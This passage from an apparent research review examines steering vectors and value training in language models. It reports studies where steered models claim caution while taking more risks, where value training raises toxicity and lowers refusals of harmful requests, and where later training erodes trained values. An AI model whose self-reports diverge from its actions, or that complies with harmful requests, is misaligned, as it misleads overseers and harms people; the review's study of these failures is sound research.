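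| The model's own choices in the task | Typical effect no larger than chance | 16 of 16 |
| Instructions to take or avoid risks in the task | 24 of 32 | 11 of 16 |

Vectors built from descriptions of people changed what the models said about themselves but not their choices, even at eight times the usual strength. Vectors built from the models' own choices changed their choices but not what they said about themselves. Only the instructions affected both, and much of their effect on choices came from superficial cues, such as a general preference for larger numbers. When Kocielnik and colleagues removed those cues from the vectors, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

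The steering directions for self-description and for choices were nearly perpendicular, so the researchers could combine them freely. Adding both shifted self-description and choices the same way in 91% of attempts. Reversing the self-description direction made models claim to be cautious while taking more risks, or the other way round, in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. Asking a steered model about its values is therefore a poor way to check whether steering has changed its behaviour.

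This is a problem for value vectors built from text about values. ConVA's contrast pairs, for example, describe characters who act for or against a value. A security vector built this way may make advice more cautious, which the value studies measure, but those studies don't show that it would make an agent invest someone's money more cautiously. A developer could instead build the vector from the agent's own choices, but might then need a new vector for every kind of decision, because a vector built from choices in one gambling task kept only 7% of its effect in the other. That experiment covers only risk-taking in single decisions, and other values could behave differently.

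Training may connect a model's words and choices more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Betley and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on risky choices then described themselves as risk-seeking. Steering vectors built from choices did not have this effect. But a developer who trains a model on value-laden text needs training on words to change choices, which Betley's result does not show.

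Ordinary post-training doesn't make a model's advice fully match the values it states. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) asked four models whether advice on a dilemma should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally each of the ten Schwartz values. The models then wrote the advice, and a judge model identified the values in it. Agreement between the stated and expressed values was 0.44 to 0.48, where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with about 0.30 for random labels. Making the models reason step by step first lowered agreement in three of them and raised it only in Gemini-3-Flash. In GPT-4o, power and achievement often appeared in the reasoning but not in the advice.

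These scores probably overstate the inconsistency, because each endorsed value that the advice doesn't mention counts as a mismatch, and few useful answers would mention them all. Even so, the advice matched the stated values only loosely. Rakshit and colleagues got larger and more reliable improvements by checking and rewriting the final advice than by correcting the reasoning that led to it.

### Behaviour nobody targeted

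A value can also carry over to situations where it is unwanted. Choi and colleagues gave their value-trained models the beginnings of sentences that tend to attract toxic continuations. The probability of a toxic continuation was 30.9%, compared with 17.0% for the untrained model and 17.7% for a model that had its value profile in the prompt. Toxic training data doesn't seem to explain the increase. The data consisted of arguments about social issues, and an automatic classifier rated only five of more than 8,000 samples as possibly toxic.

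Choi and colleagues argue that the models behave like people who hold the values in question. Across the 154 models, those trained to value hedonism more gave more harmful answers to requests involving physical harm, which matches research linking hedonism to risky behaviour. Models trained to value power more produced more hate speech but less deception. Some links are harder to explain. Universalism, concern for all people and nature, had one of the strongest links to harmful answers about deception and political campaigning. Telling the models to disregard universalism lowered the harmfulness of their answers about deception from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, a larger drop than an explicit safety instruction produced.

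The values may not explain the whole rise in toxicity. The comparison models were trained on general instructions, grammar corrections and summaries of conversations, so training on one-sided arguments of any kind could account for some of it. The prompted model may also have been safer partly because it followed its profile less closely.

Arora and colleagues tested their models on 500 harmful requests. Models trained and prompted for empathy, honesty or legality refused more often than the originals, and those for violence or deception refused less often. Refusals fell most with creativity, a value that a user or developer would have little reason to suspect. The comparison isn't quite even, because the creativity dataset had 30,779 pairs and the violence dataset had 637, so training for creativity was almost 50 times as long over the same five epochs. The instruction to be creative was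 also still in the prompt during the test and may have encouraged some of the compliance by itself.

All 15 values made the models more empathetic and validating in tone, even values such as legality that have little to do with comforting people. Scores in general knowledge and mathematics hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would have missed both effects.

Activation steering can bring out harmful behaviour that nobody targeted too, according to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

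### After further training

Later rounds of training can weaken what a model learned in earlier ones. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) started with a Llama 3.1 8B model trained on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They then trained copies of it on either general helpfulness or coding, some with SFT on 5,000 examples and others with reinforcement learning on 1,500 prompts. The reinforcement learning used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. A judge model scored each copy's compassion on 30 English questions involving animals.

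| Further training | Compassion score |
|---|---|
| None | 60.2% |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on coding | 30.3% |
| Reinforcement learning on helpfulness | 15.4% |

In one question, a farmer asks how to manage wild horses that are ruining the pasture. The model with helpfulness SFT immediately discussed culling, fencing, permits and costs. The model with coding SFT suggested culling too, but also discussed humane methods, fertility control and rehoming.

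Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data interfere with compassion because both involve opinions and judgements, while code occupies a more separate part of the model. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that instruction data can quickly shift a model's stances as a side effect. The later training was entirely in English, but it also changed the score on questions in other languages, which fell from 38.6% to 22.9% after helpfulness SFT and rose to 48.6% after coding SFT.

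But the helpfulness dataset, Dolly, has known quality problems, and training on it also lowered the model's score on the benchmark's control questions from 56% to 22%. Some of the lost compassion may therefore reflect worse answers overall. The reinforcement learning runs don't allow a clean comparison because they used different reward models for coding and helpfulness, and the compassion score still fell by half after training on coding. Results on a broader test of moral reasoning are inconsistent. In two runs on the same English questions, coding SFT led helpfulness SFT by 25.5 points in one and 2.8 in the other.

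A value vector is stored outside the weights, so further training can't weaken it in this way, but it can change how the model responds to the vector. Suppose that after an update, the direction for security has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the old vector. A push of 5 along the old vector then moves the activation by 4 along the new direction and by 3 perpendicular to it. The steering loses a fifth of its intended effect, and the perpendicular movement has unknown consequences. Later layers may also have learned to use the direction differently, which a comparison of the vectors wouldn't reveal.

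None of these studies tested a value vector on an updated copy of the model that produced it. The persona vectors of Chen and colleagues give some reason to hope that one would still work. They still tracked traits such as sycophancy while fine-tuning changed the model, so they must have kept some of their meaning.

After a model update, rebuilding the steering vector is safer than trusting the old one, and the old contrast pairs are a reasonable starting point. Tan and colleagues found that behaviours that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77), so good pairs are likely to remain good after an update. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) recommend taking the pairs from the model's own fine-tuning data. Safety examples from the training mixture of Tülu-3-8B, an open model, steered it more strongly than outside datasets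 did. The same examples also worked better than the outside datasets on the control model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the quality of the examples may matter more than whether the model has seen them.

A trained value takes more work to restore than a steered one, because the developer has to repeat the training or mix value data into every later round. A separately stored LoRA adapter is more like a steering vector, because later training leaves it intact but may change how well it fits the model.

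### Whether a direction has one meaning

Activation steering relies on some version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model represents each high-level concept as a direction in activation space. Hewitt tests two claims that often come with it, first that moving further along a direction makes the same concept more intense, and second that adding two directions combines their concepts. A slider for security depends on the first claim, and steering towards several values at once depends on the second.

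Hewitt's single vector, which steers a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths, is a counterexample to the first. It may sound impossible for a plain addition to do this, but the layers after the addition aren't linear. Suppose a later layer contains three neurons that respond to the size of the push, x, and combine to give

$$\max(0, x-1) - 2\max(0, x-2) + \max(0, x-3)$$

This is 1 when x is 2, and 0 when x is below 1 or above 3. A second set of neurons could respond only around x = 5 and trigger a different behaviour. The same direction would then have different effects at different strengths.

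In another experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer towards a different task but, when added together, steer towards an unrelated third task. A similar mechanism would explain this result. A neuron that computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x and y are the two vectors' contributions to its input, outputs 0 when one contribution is 1 and the other is 0, but outputs 1 when both are 1.

Both results show only that vectors with these properties exist. Hewitt used gradient training to find them, and this search could adjust thousands of coordinates in each vector. By contrast, nobody trained a security vector to have a different effect at double strength. One could therefore object that the constructed vectors are unnatural and provide little evidence about ordinary ones. Hewitt replies that a difference between average activations is also an odd object, that trained vectors steer better,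 and that anyone who relies on naturalness should define it.

The reply works against the strict hypothesis, since one counterexample is enough to refute it. It's less persuasive as a warning about ordinary steering, where what matters is how often such behaviour occurs when no one is trying to produce it. With trained vectors, Xu and colleagues measured a nearly linear rise in preference, which looks much more like a dial than four separate switches. Hewitt accepts that additive steering works well and that some directions may be truly linear.

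A smooth change in behaviour over a moderate range of steering strengths is weaker evidence than it seems for the hypothesis that a direction keeps its meaning everywhere. As Tan and colleagues point out, any continuous function looks linear over a small enough neighbourhood. Their vectors also had the opposite of the intended effect on some prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis unless the vectors had missed the concept.

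Other evidence suggests that a concept may have no single direction. Braun and colleagues built vectors for the same behaviours from the same questions in seven prompt formats. The vectors performed about equally well, yet the cosine similarity between them was sometimes as low as 0.07. Kocielnik and colleagues found that instructions and past choices produced nearly separate directions, each of which could change how much risk a model took. Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* tested 950 concepts on Gemma-2-2B-IT. The sparse autoencoder feature that matched a concept was among the 20 strongest features in that concept's steering vector at most 0.4% of the time. The autoencoder's features could be as much at fault as the vectors, but the result doesn't support the idea that a steering vector is simply the model's own representation of a concept.

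Gao (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering*, proposes replacing the single direction with a cylinder. Under this hypothesis, a concept has a central axis and a plane around it, and only some sectors of the plane are sensitive to steering. The same vector can then have different effects on two prompts because they fall in different sectors, which would explain the failures on individual questions.

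Among value-steering methods, those that steer several values at once would be most affected if these doubts are right. The correction for overlapping vectors, for example, assumes that movements along the vectors affect the rest of the model as independent changes in security, conformity and so on. A developer who offers users a slider from 0 to 2 would need to test answers at several settings, with the other sliders in different positions.
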